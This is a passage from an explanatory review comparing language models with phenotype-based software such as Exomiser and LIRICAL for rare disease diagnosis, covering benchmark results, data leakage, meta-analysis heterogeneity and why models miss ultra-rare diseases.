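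Yang and colleagues ran Exomiser on 5,213 Phenopacket Store patients with the same 378 diseases and got a top-1 accuracy of 27.0%, compared with the 35.5% reported by Reese and colleagues. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because Yang and colleagues' main scores required the exact Orphanet code, whereas Reese and colleagues merged the genetic subtypes of a disease. The 8.5-point difference between the two Exomiser results is large compared with the 12-point gap between Exomiser and o1-preview. But the 27.0% cannot be compared with o1-preview's 23.6%, because the stricter rule would probably have lowered o1-preview's score too. The text of Yang and colleagues' article gives no GPT-5 score for these patients.

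Chen and colleagues reran the benchmark with gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Exomiser and LIRICAL. All four had a lower top-5 accuracy than Chen and colleagues' own model, which scored 48.2%, but the article's text does not give their individual scores. Exomiser's original top-3 accuracy was 46.3%, so its top-5 accuracy in the new run was at most slightly higher.

Exomiser and LIRICAL also outperformed a language model in a test by a group in Xiamen. In *GraphRareBench*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) created artificial patients from disease annotations and used 237 of them for testing. They gave each patient two to four HPO terms and replaced nearly all of these with the next more general term. Every tool ranked the same list of candidate diseases, usually about 70. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released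 in April 2026.

| Tool | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL | 35.9% | 69.2% | 79.3% |
| Exomiser | 16.0% | 48.9% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.0% | 37.6% | 57.0% |
| Basic HPO similarity | 7.2% | 21.9% | 38.4% |

Exomiser's 5-point lead in top-1 accuracy amounts to only 12 cases because the test had so few patients. LIRICAL's lead is much more convincing. One likely reason for that lead is that LIRICAL has a specific rule for terms that are more general than the disease's annotation, as almost every term in this test was.

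The test favours phenotype-based software, because Guo and colleagues built the patients from the kind of annotations that the software uses. Real patients have findings that are missing from the annotations. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the original, more specific terms, its top-1 accuracy rose to 16.0%, the same accuracy that Exomiser reached with the vaguer terms.

### Newer models on Phenopacket Store

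Jiang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their fusion study, on the 2,227 patients from the newer release of Phenopacket Store. It listed the correct disease first for 16.6% of them. Phenotype-based software appeared to do far better, with LIRICAL scoring 48.7% and Phenomizer 44.8%.

Those scores depend heavily on data leakage. Curators often use the same paper to create a patient's phenopacket and to annotate the patient's disease, so the software may be comparing a patient with a description of that same patient. The researchers removed every annotation whose only source was the paper describing the test patient, and ran the programs again:

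| Tool | Top-1 with all annotations | Top-1 after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity score alone | 64.8% | 25.9% |
| LIRICAL 2.4.1 | 48.7% | 17.2% |
| Phenomizer | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 17.9% | Not affected |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.6% | Not affected |

Baichuan-M2-32B, a Chinese medical model, was the best of the eight open models in the study. After the correction, it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were ahead of Phenomizer and within a point of LIRICAL, and only the plain similarity score was still clearly ahead of both.

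The corrected figures are not a perfectly fair comparison either. The removal left some diseases with no annotations, which made a correct answer impossible. It also did not account for the possibility that the language models were trained on the same papers. The fair result probably lies somewhere between the two columns.

Jiang and colleagues left Exomiser out of this test because its phenotype-only mode ranks genes before diseases. Its result of 35.5% in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues could also be too high, by an unknown amount, because of shared source papers, since Exomiser uses HPO annotations and the patients came from the same collection.

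The same Glasgow group compared newer models with Exomiser in another study, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They took a random sample of 2,000 patients from the collection and gave every tool only the findings that were present. They reported results separately for diseases that affect at least 10 people in a million and for rarer diseases, which they call ultra-rare. Some researchers reserve that term for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The smallest model in the table, Llama-3.1-8B, is a general model from Meta that can run on a hospital's own computers.

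| Tool | Top-1, at least 10 in a million | Top-1, fewer than 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| The researchers' own phenotype program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, phenotype-only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

All three DeepSeek configurations were more accurate than Exomiser for both the more common and the rarer diseases. Even Llama-3.1-8B was nearly twice as accurate as Exomiser for the more common diseases, but Exomiser was almost three times as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B for the rarer ones. Which tool is more accurate overall can therefore depend on how many patients from each group a test includes.

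DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best score, 22.4%, is slightly too high. With reasoning on, the model returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 patients with rarer diseases, and the missing cases were harder than average. Counting them as failures lowers the score to about 20%, which is still well above Exomiser's.

Exomiser's scores here are much lower than in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues. One reason may be that the Glasgow group judged Exomiser by gene and the other tools by disease. A clinician may be able to identify a disease such as Bardet-Biedl syndrome from the symptoms, but not which of its many genes is responsible. The study is therefore good evidence that newer models have improved, but weaker evidence that they now name diseases better than Exomiser does.

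The researchers' own program, which adds up the information content of shared HPO terms, was the most accurate tool for the rarer diseases. It led the DeepSeek configurations by 3 to 10 points, but these leads could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for patients who share a disease. Its 25.6% score was already calculated without annotations that come only from the patient's own paper. Under a stricter check for shared sources, the score fell to 5.2%, below all three DeepSeek configurations.

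### Knowing when to trust the first answer

A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful if it can pick out the cases in which it is probably right. Its overall accuracy limits how well this can work. Suppose that a tool is right for a share p of all patients, and a doctor accepts its first answer only for the share c with the highest confidence. Then:

Highest possible accuracy among accepted answers = min(1, p/c)

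Llama-3.1-8B was right for 4.6% of patients with rarer diseases. If a doctor accepted only its most confident 10% of answers, at most 46% of them could be correct, even if they included every correct answer the model gave. The actual figure would be much lower. When the Glasgow group relied on the stated confidence of four small models, only 2% to 18% of the accepted answers were correct.

In phenotype-based software, the signal is different: it is the gap between the scores of the first and second candidates. Among the 10% of patients for whom Exomiser's gap was widest, its first answer was correct for 29.0%, compared with 13.3% overall. The figure for the researchers' own program was much higher, at 74% to 81%. However, the signal depends on thorough coding. The program never marked a patient with only one or two recorded findings as a confident case, although it was nearly as accurate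 for these patients as for those with 8 to 11.

The larger models have mostly caught up here too. For the three DeepSeek configurations, using the model's stated confidence to select correct answers worked about as well as using the gap from the phenotype program.

### The age of the tested models

Reese and colleagues published their benchmark in a journal in February 2026, but they had already released the same scores in a May 2025 preprint, and most of the models they tested date from 2024. The 12-point gap therefore applies to models about two years older than those of December 2026.

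The later tests on Phenopacket Store used open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4. No published study appears to compare Exomiser with GPT-5 or a newer closed model on these patients. Such a comparison would not take much work, because the 5,213 prompts and Exomiser's answers are already public. To be convincing, it would also need a new Exomiser run without the annotations that come only from each patient's own source paper.

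## How the choice of test cases changes the score

GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first for 19.9% of the patients that Chimirri and colleagues took from Phenopacket Store. It did so for 46.1% of the 152 Chinese patient records that Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* reports that its first answer was right for 77.7% of 121 descriptions based on China's official rare disease catalogue. The scoring rules also differed, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a wide gap.

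*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of published results. Four of the studies tested a model both alone and as part of an augmented system, so there were 19 results. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, with a pooled average of 43.3%.

### What the pooled figure means

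Nguyen and colleagues report an I² of 99.6%. I² estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, with larger tests given more weight. If all 19 tests measured the same underlying accuracy, Q would be about 18 and I² would be near zero. An I² of 99.6% corresponds to a Q of about 4,500.

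I² can be high even when results are close together, because in tests with thousands of patients even small differences are larger than chance would explain. The two Phenopacket Store results in the meta-analysis, 19.9% and 23.6%, have an I² of 95% between them. The estimated variance between studies, which Nguyen and colleagues also report, is a better measure of how far apart the results are. It implies that a new study of the same general kind could find a top-1 accuracy anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The published 95% confidence interval, 35.1% to 51.6%, is much narrower because it describes the uncertainty of the average.

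When results vary this much, the standard pooling method gives small and large tests similar weight. A test with 45 skeletal dysplasia patients gets about 86% as much weight as the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, which has 5,213 patients. Weighting the results by number of patients would give an average of about 38%.

The pooled figure also overrepresents the better systems, because Nguyen and colleagues used the numbers in each paper's abstract. From Reese and colleagues, they took o1-preview's 23.6% but not the lower scores of Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and MedFound-176B. Their total of 39,529 cases counts patients twice in the four studies that contributed two results. Counting them once gives 29,403, though some of those patients appear in more than one study.

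### RareBench and Phenopacket Store

Nguyen and colleagues had planned to explain the variation by system type and input format. Neither explained much of it, since I² stayed above 95% within each group. They then compared test sets and found a pooled top-1 accuracy of 52.0% for six results on RareBench and 21.7% for the two on Phenopacket Store. They call this comparison exploratory because they chose it after seeing the data.

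*RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,185 patients with 421 rare diseases. Of these patients, 1,122 came from public collections and the rest from unpublished records at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Later studies often use only the public cases. The researchers removed patients with an uncertain diagnosis or fewer than three findings, which probably made the test easier.

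Part of the 30-point gap comes from differences between the tools tested. Both Phenopacket Store results are from standalone models, while two of the six RareBench results, 55.9% and 82.0%, appear to be from augmented systems. The other four average about 44%. Comparing the same model on both test sets avoids this problem. GPT-4o scored 46.0% on 100 RareBench patients, more than twice its score on Phenopacket Store. DeepRare's scores also ranged from 29% to 73% across public test sets.

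The table shows how four test sets differ. MAC Medline consists of case reports published after 2022.

| Test set | Patients | Diseases | Patients per disease | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Top-1, best standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese records used by Ao and colleagues | 152 | 66 | 2.3 | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 1,122–2,185 | 301–421 | 4–5 | 29.3% | 32.3–46.0% |
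| MAC Medline | 302 | 301 | 1 | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% |
| Phenopacket Store | 4,917–5,213 | 360–378 | 14 | 52.8% | 19.9–23.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues report 7.2 to 8.5 patients per disease for Phenopacket Store. They appear to have divided the number of patients by the 694 diseases in a newer release, but the two tests in their analysis covered only 360 and 378 diseases.

### Ultra-rare diseases

Accuracy tends to fall as the share of ultra-rare diseases rises. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that standalone models lose 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in that share. The trend accounts for 55% of the variation, but it is based on only a few test sets. At that rate, scores on RareBench and Phenopacket Store would differ by about 14 points, roughly half the gap in the pooled scores.

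The shares of ultra-rare diseases are uncertain because the researchers could not match every disease to an entry in Orphanet, their source for how common each one is. In Phenopacket Store, they matched only 49.1% of the 694 diseases, or about 341, and about 180 of those (52.8%) were ultra-rare. Depending on how many of the unmatched diseases are ultra-rare, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 77%. For RareBench, where they matched 90.7%, the range is only 27% to 36%. Phenopacket Store very probably has a larger share of ultra-rare diseases, but the size of the difference is unclear. The 52.8% also describes the newer release and counts each disease once, no matter how many patients have it.

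Results from two parts of RareBench suggest that rarity has a smaller effect than the overall trend implies. About 5% of the diseases in RAMEDIS, the metabolic disease set, are ultra-rare, compared with about 45% in the set drawn from the published cases used to test LIRICAL. Nguyen and colleagues give standalone scores of 35.5% to 42.5% for RAMEDIS and 25.7% to 38.1% for the LIRICAL set. These ranges overlap, whereas the trend would predict a drop of about 23 points.

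The best standalone models scored about half as high on MAC Medline as on RareBench, although the two have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. This is further evidence that rarity does not fully explain the differences in scores.

### Many patients with one disease

Diseases that appear repeatedly in a test set can have far more influence on the score than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have the same disease, which a model always recognises. The other 40 patients each have a different disease, and the model recognises 8 of them. Its accuracy is 68% if every patient counts equally, but 22% (9 of 41 diseases) if every disease counts equally. The repetition does not make later patients easier to diagnose, because a standalone model does not learn from one test patient to the next.

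Phenopacket Store is less imbalanced, but its groups still range from 1 to 463 patients in version 0.1.19, according to Danis and colleagues. The largest group makes up 7% of the collection, so it alone could raise or lower a tool's score by up to 7 percentage points. Reporting the average accuracy per disease next to the usual score would reveal this effect.

A model scores higher when it has been trained on patients with the same diseases as the test patients. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such model, MINT, which had a top-1 accuracy of 47.6% for diseases that were in its training data and 7.0% for diseases that were not. They recommend keeping some diseases out of training entirely and testing on those.

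Test sets with many patients per disease may contain better-known diseases, since doctors have published more about them, but these sets don't always produce higher scores. Phenopacket Store has the most patients per disease in the table and some of the lowest scores.

### Textbook descriptions

Some tests describe a disease instead of a patient. Kendall Flaharty and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote questions about 63 genetic conditions for *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (2024). They picked three to five typical symptoms of each condition from textbooks and other reference works, then asked ten models for the most likely genetic condition. Initial accuracy ranged from 21% to 90%, and GPT-4 scored highest, according to NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written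 descriptions* (2024).

The models did much worse when NIH patients described their conditions in their own words, in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The best model was right 21% of the time and the worst 1%. Many of these patients had extremely rare conditions, so the researchers also wrote standard questions about the same conditions. Accuracy improved, which means that the patients' wording or choice of details mattered, not only the rarity of their conditions. Accuracy on the textbook questions also fell when the researchers used plain language, such as "a big head" instead of "macrocephaly".

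*Performance of ChatGPT-4o* tested the model on 121 descriptions from China's national rare disease registry, one for each disease in the first edition of the catalogue. The researchers removed disease names, subtypes and genetic variants. The reported accuracy of 90.1% (109 cases) counts a case as correct if the disease was either the main diagnosis or one of five alternatives. The main diagnosis was correct in 94 cases (77.7%), and the other 15 were correct only because of an alternative. The reviewers also accepted broader disease categories.

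Llama-3.1-70B, the general model that Meditron3-70B is built on, also reached 90.1% with the English descriptions. Meditron3-70B's top-10 accuracy on Phenopacket Store was between 23.2% and 31%. Its extra medical training may have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but GPT-4o, which had no such training, also scored much lower on the second kind of test than on the first.

A disease is easier to recognise from a summary than from most patients who have it. If a disease has eight features that each occur independently in 70% of patients, only about 6% of patients have all eight, but a textbook may list them all. The textbook also leaves out findings unrelated to the disease, such as a patient's high blood pressure.

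The choice of diseases makes the Chinese test even easier. The catalogue only includes diseases with an established method of diagnosis and an available treatment, which excludes many recently discovered conditions. The test is reasonable evidence that a model has learned the typical features of these 121 diseases, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise them in a patient with half of those features.

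### Patients from hospital records

Ao and colleagues used records of real patients from a Chinese case repository, and only information from before the diagnosis. They kept the history, physical examination and routine laboratory results, but removed genetic tests, biopsies and other findings that would give the answer away. Each model listed five diagnoses:

| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
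| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini Advanced | 51.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.8% | 57.2% |

The study reports 26.3% for "human physicians", but this is the score of one kidney specialist. Three specialists started, and two withdrew because the cases were too complex. The third had to diagnose muscle, brain and metabolic diseases as well as kidney diseases, and sometimes could not think of five possibilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with doctors who specialise in those conditions. The diseases were also comparatively common, including multiple sclerosis and Marfan syndrome. Of those that Nguyen and colleagues could look up in Orphanet, apparently only one was ultra-rare.

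RareBench includes a stronger comparison with doctors. Chen and colleagues selected 75 records from the Peking hospital, covering 16 diseases in five specialties, and removed clues to the diagnosis. They recruited 50 physicians, ten from each specialty, and assigned each record to four of them for diagnosis.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, extracted findings | 52.0% | 74.7% | 82.7% |
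| GPT-4, text of the record | 45.3% | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| Physicians with books and web tools | 44.7% | 51.1% | 52.4% |
| Physicians without them | 40.7% | 46.8% | 48.1% |

Given the same text, GPT-4 and the physicians who could look things up ranked the correct diagnosis first about equally often. GPT-4 had a large lead when any of the top ten answers counted, but this may be partly because it listed more diagnoses, since the physicians' scores hardly rose after the third answer. Both did poorly in cardiology, where diagnosis often depends on heart scans and other tests.

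GPT-4's top-1 accuracy was about 20 points higher on this subset of 75 patients than on RareBench as a whole, where it was 32.3%. The same team ran both tests, but for the subset it picked high-quality records covering only 16 diseases.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to use test cases closer to ordinary hospital care. They used software to search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of American hospital records. The software found candidate diseases in 223 patients. Four medical students checked these, and the team kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. The same software extracted an average of 128 findings per patient, compared with 14 to 16 HPO terms in the Phenopacket Store benchmarks.

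On real hospital records, the best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19.3% of patients and in the top ten for 35.2%. Typical patients were easier to diagnose here too, as the models did better when more of the patient's findings matched the features that Orphanet lists for the disease.

This test may be harder than a real consultation. A doctor would know why the patient came to hospital and which findings were new, but the models received a long list without this information. Some of the 128 findings probably came from other illnesses or from treatment. A rare disease in the notes could also be an old diagnosis with little connection to the current stay. The students checked the diseases but not the extracted findings. The team did not test closed models, such as GPT-5.

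Patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, are even harder to diagnose because other doctors have already failed. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten 'diagnostic odyssey' for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports diagnostic rates of 13.3% and 10.0% for two language models on these patients. The historical rate for clinical review was 5.6%. Diagnosing 13% of them may be more useful to medicine than correctly diagnosing 90% of textbook descriptions.

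Nearly all of these tests leave out patients without a rare disease, so they cannot measure false alarms. In one part of RareBench, however, 467 of the 527 records belong to patients with common diseases that resemble rare ones. GPT-4 had to choose from 77 diseases and ranked the right one first in 46.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues give a single score for the whole group, which does not show how often GPT-4 mistook a common disease for a rare one.

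### Case reports that models may have read

Many test patients come from published case reports, and a language model may have been trained on those reports, including the diagnoses. A model that has memorized a patient's case will score better on it than on a new, unpublished case. Nguyen and colleagues rated the risk of this data leakage as high for 18 of their 19 results. Learning from medical papers is not a problem in itself, since doctors do it too.

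Prompts built from phenopackets make it harder for a model to recall the source paper, because they list HPO terms in a fixed order instead of repeating the paper's sentences. Meditron-70B's training text may also have included the papers but not each patient's findings, since it left out the tables. Outsiders can't check what GPT-4o or o1-preview were trained on, because OpenAI has not published their training data.

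The best safeguard against leakage is to test a model on cases published after its training data ends. MAC Medline comes closest to this among the test sets in the meta-analysis, and its result is the only one that Nguyen and colleagues did not rate as high-risk for leakage. Its low standalone scores, 16.2% to 19.7%, are consistent with leakage having raised scores elsewhere. However, journals often publish single case reports because the patient is unusual, which could also explain the low scores. A cutoff of 2022 also prevents leakage only for models with older training data, and OpenAI trained later versions of GPT-4 on newer text.

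Testing on unpublished records also guards against leakage. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have been trained on the 75 records from the Peking hospital, which cover 16 diseases, but it still ranked the correct disease first for about half of them. Leakage therefore cannot be the only reason that language models succeed, at least for those diseases.

Researchers could also divide the Phenopacket Store patients by the date of the source paper. If a model did worse on patients from papers published after its training ended, leakage would be one possible reason. Newer papers also describe more newly discovered diseases, so the fairest comparison would be between patients with the same disease in older and newer papers. No published study appears to have done this for both Exomiser and language models.

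### Annotations from the same papers

Phenotype-based software can benefit from leakage too, because some HPO annotations come from the same papers as the Phenopacket Store patients. This overlap has become more likely since about 2018, when HPO curators stopped relying on text mining and began adding annotations by hand from medical papers.

The two resources are also becoming more closely connected. GA4GH phenotools' *phenotype.hpoa output* describes software that turns a group of phenopackets directly into HPO annotations. One sample row records acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in 3 of 20 patients with Noonan syndrome 2, and gives the source paper and a date in April 2024. In October 2024, Danis and colleagues wrote that the Monarch Initiative was changing its annotation process to use phenopackets as well.

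How much this leakage helps depends on how many other patients contributed to the profile. If one of the three patients with leukaemia were the test patient, a fair annotation would exclude that patient, lowering the frequency only from 15% (3 of 20) to about 11% (2 of 19). But if a disease is known from a single patient, all of its annotations may come from the test patient, and the match will be nearly perfect. Leakage therefore probably helps most with ultra-rare diseases, and Phenopacket Store contains many of them.

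It is not known how much this affected the June 2024 data that Reese and colleagues used for Exomiser. They do not list it among their limitations, and nobody appears to have published a check of that release. Some overlap is likely, since curators had been working from published papers for about six years by then. Removing shared sources sharply lowered LIRICAL's accuracy in the 2026 study by Jiang, Peng and colleagues. The effect on Exomiser may have been smaller because curators had less time to add data from phenopackets to the 2024 annotations, and because Exomiser also uses Orphanet's annotations, which come from expert panels.

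Anyone with the files could count how many of the 726 papers behind the benchmark also supplied HPO annotations. The name of each phenopacket contains the PubMed number of its source paper, and HPO's annotation file has a field for the source of each row. Matching the two would also show which rows a new Exomiser run should leave out.

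## Why language models miss uncommon diseases

A language model can miss a rare disease because it never learned about it. Or it may describe the disease well when given its name, but fail to identify it from a patient's findings. It may also name the disease but rank it too low. The remedy depends on the cause, since better ranking can't help if the model never names the disease.

Suppose a model misses a patient with geleophysic dysplasia. Three follow-up requests would help to find out why:

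| Follow-up request | Never learned | Learned but not recalled | Ranked too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe geleophysic dysplasia | Vague or wrong features | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| List 50 possible diseases for this patient | Missing | Usually missing | Present |
| Choose from 20 diseases, including the right one | Little better than a guess | Usually right | Often still wrong |

No published study appears to have used all three requests with the same model and the same patients, though several have used one or two of them.

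### Missing from the list, or too low on it

For their test set RareArena (2026), Chen et al. collected case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. One task gave the model only what doctors knew before any confirmatory test, in 49,760 cases covering 4,597 diseases. The other gave complete information, in 22,901 cases. GPT-4o was the best of ten models on both:

| Position of the correct disease | Before confirmatory tests | Complete information |
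|---|---|---|
| First | 33.1% | 64.2% |
| Second to fifth | 23.8% | 21.7% |
| Not in the first five | 43.1% | 14.1% |

Before confirmatory tests, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 33.1% of cases and included it among its five answers in 56.9%. Perfect reordering of those answers would have corrected about a third of its misses. In the remaining misses, the correct disease was not among the five.

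GPT-4o left out far fewer diseases when it had complete information, so it had probably learned many of the diseases it left out in the harder task but needed stronger evidence to name them. However, the two tasks used different sets of cases, and a confirmatory test result can nearly identify the disease. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of the reports.

Small models have a more basic problem with the rarest diseases, which they often fail to suggest. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang and colleagues tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters on diseases that affect fewer than 10 people in a million. Four of the eight included the correct disease in their first five answers for fewer than 5% of patients, so reordering those answers would do almost nothing.

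### What models write when given the name

Groza and colleagues tested models on diseases instead of patient cases. They gave six general models the names and synonyms of 10,892 Orphanet diseases, one disease at a time, and asked for the core features and causal genes of each. The six were two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The study did not include a medical model such as Meditron-70B.

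Software converted the features to HPO terms, and the researchers compared them with the curated annotations using the Jaccard index:

J = number of terms on both lists / number of terms on either list

Suppose the curated list for a disease is polar cataract, hearing impairment, seizures and short stature, and a model outputs cataract, hearing impairment and seizures. Two terms are on both lists and five are on at least one, so the index is 2/5, or 0.40. "Cataract" does not count as a match because the curated term is "Polar cataract".

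The median index was below 0.10 for all six models, and below 0.05 for three of the open ones. Counting only the features that Orphanet lists as frequent raised the median only slightly, to 0.11 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-4o. The median annotated Orphanet disease has about 15 terms. If a model also lists 15, an index below 0.10 means the lists share at most two terms.

Curated lists also differ from each other, so this is less serious than it sounds. For Fanconi anemia, the OMIM and Orphanet annotations share only 36 of 285 terms, an index of about 0.13.

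Some of the models' extra features were correct. Groza and colleagues reviewed 130 features that the commercial models had proposed in body systems where Orphanet listed nothing for the disease. They found published evidence for 42.3%, and OMIM already listed another 27.0%. The remaining 30.7% were invalid.

Semantic similarity, which gives credit for related terms, was about 0.55 for the commercial models and 0.40 for the open ones. The smaller open models tended to write short lists of very general terms, such as "Intellectual disability", which hardly help to distinguish between diseases because they apply to so many.

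The models did better on genes. Claude named a median of 64% of the genes that the databases link to a disease, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and between 35% and 50% for the open models. All of them also added genes that the databases do not list.

Getting from a patient's findings to a gene is much harder. In the 2024 test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 listed the right gene among its first ten for only 13.9% of patients, and it never named 104 of the 165 genes responsible for their diseases. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different diseases, and findings alone often cannot identify a gene. Still, one would expect a gap this wide if models can use much of their knowledge only when the prompt names the disease.

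The way medical papers are written may contribute to this. A paper usually names the disease in its title and then describes the patients, so a model trained to predict the next word is trained more often to predict findings from a disease's name than to predict the name from findings.

### Model-written profiles in LIRICAL

Groza and colleagues then tested whether the models' knowledge was good enough for diagnosis if other software did the searching. For each model, they replaced the annotations in LIRICAL, which scores every disease by likelihood ratios, with the profiles that the model had written, and ran LIRICAL on about 8,000 phenopackets.

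LIRICAL found the correct disease less often with every model's profiles than with the HPO annotations, whether measured by its first answer, its top five or its top ten. But Claude's profiles worked as well as Orphanet's curated annotations, and GPT-4o's worked nearly as well. Orphanet is probably the fairer comparison, because some HPO annotations come from the same papers as the test patients.

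The researchers also gave the phenopackets directly to the six models and asked for a diagnosis. The models rarely included the correct disease in their first ten answers for more than 10% of patients.

A profile that shares two terms with the curated list can still be useful, because LIRICAL gives partial credit for related terms and the right disease only has to fit the patient better than the other candidates. LIRICAL also starts with a complete list of candidates, whereas a language model answering directly must generate its own. The result suggests that the commercial models' weakness was mainly in searching for and ranking diseases, and less in the information they had stored.

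The choice of test diseases limits this conclusion. For each model, Groza and colleagues kept only patients whose disease had features in that model's profiles. They also ran a test limited to diseases that every source covered. Both rules exclude diseases for which a model produced no usable features, which are the clearest cases of a disease it never learned. The tests therefore can't show how common such cases are.

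However, the models had written a profile for every disease in the common set, so a complete lack of knowledge cannot explain why they did so badly when asked for a diagnosis.

The size of the gap is less certain. In the ten-language study, GPT-4o listed the correct disease among its first ten answers for 31.2% of patients from the same collection, whereas models rarely exceeded 10% here. The prompt, or the matching of answers to Orphanet names, probably lowered the direct scores. A better prompt would have narrowed LIRICAL's lead.

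A second group reached a similar result with newer models. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, had four models write profiles of 1,320 diseases and used a separate ranking program to match patients to them. They compared this system with GPT-5 diagnosing the same patients directly:

- For 674 patients from collections that describe people by HPO terms, the system's top-1 accuracy was about 2.3 times GPT-5's.
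- For 6,364 patients described in ordinary prose from published case reports, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate.

GPT-5 evidently had much less trouble naming the disease when given a narrative. This is consistent with a failure to recall the name from bare lists of findings, although GPT-5 may also have been trained on the published reports. The system's task was easier in one respect, since it only had to rank 1,320 diseases.

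Three of the four models searched the web while writing their profiles, so most of the profiles do not test stored knowledge alone. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, had no web search, but its profiles still led to better rankings than reports written by experts for the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient organisation.

Yan and colleagues also gave their final ranking model only the names of the 20 leading candidates, without the profiles. Its rankings were worse for every set of candidates, so a model with just 8 billion parameters needs more than the correct candidate's name to rank it well.

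### Rare in the population or rare in print

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a disease's prevalence and the quality of the models' profiles of it, which suggests that the models do not simply have less information about rarer diseases. Profiles of Leydig cell hypoplasia, an extremely rare disorder of sexual development, were about as close to the curated version as those of tuberous sclerosis, which is far more common.

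Diagnosis looks very different. Jiang and colleagues divided their patients by how common the disease is. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the researchers' own phenotype program:

| People affected | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, top-1 | Phenotype program, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 in 100,000 | 45.8% | 34.0% |
| 1–9 in a million | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 0.4% | 25.2% |

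In the last row, Qwen was right for about 3 of 703 patients.

The two studies suggest that models can often describe very rare diseases that they almost never diagnose. But the studies tested different models, and a disease's name can reveal some of its features. A model needs no special knowledge to write that "epidermolysis bullosa simplex with pyloric atresia" involves pyloric atresia, a blocked stomach outlet. Names like this could make a model's profiles of obscure diseases look accurate even when it knows little about them.

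Jiang and colleagues argue that the phenotype program's steadier accuracy proves that the input contained the information needed for a diagnosis, so the models must have failed to use it. That rules out the explanation that the patients' findings were too vague, but it does not show that the models had learned the diseases, because the program can look up a profile of every disease. The program's accuracy is also uncertain, since it fell sharply under a stricter check for shared sources.

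Model size seems to matter more than extra reasoning. For diseases affecting fewer than 10 people in a million, none of the small models exceeded 4.6%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, reached 15.8%. Turning on reasoning in the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro added only 1.9 points among patients for whom it gave a usable answer both with and without reasoning. If the main fault were in searching and ranking, time to consider more candidate diagnoses should have helped more. Larger models can store more facts, so these results are some evidence that missing knowledge is part of the problem, at least in small models. The DeepSeek models are also newer, which may account for some of their lead.

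A few famous diseases make rarity appear to matter more than it does. Of the 1,167 patients with the more common diseases, 405 had neurofibromatosis type 1. When each disease is weighted equally, rather than each patient, the small models' typical accuracy on the more common diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%. They are then 2 to 6 times as accurate on these diseases as on the rarer ones, rather than 9 to 25 times.

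Prevalence may also be a proxy for the amount of text about a disease. According to Jiang and colleagues, the RareArena researchers found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, and linked differences in accuracy to how often PubMed, an index of medical papers, mentions each disease. All of RareArena's patients come from published reports, so even its rarest diseases have been written about. For example, a disease with 50 patients and 200 papers may be easier for a model to diagnose than one with 5,000 patients and 20 papers.

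Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing diseases with similar numbers of patients in Phenopacket Store, which they used as a rough measure of attention from researchers. The gap between more common and rarer diseases hardly changed. However, the most closely matched comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases, and patient counts in one collection are a poor measure of how much text about a disease a model was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy falls as a test set's share of ultra-rare diseases rises, but this result is ambiguous in the same way.

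### Learning from a dozen patients

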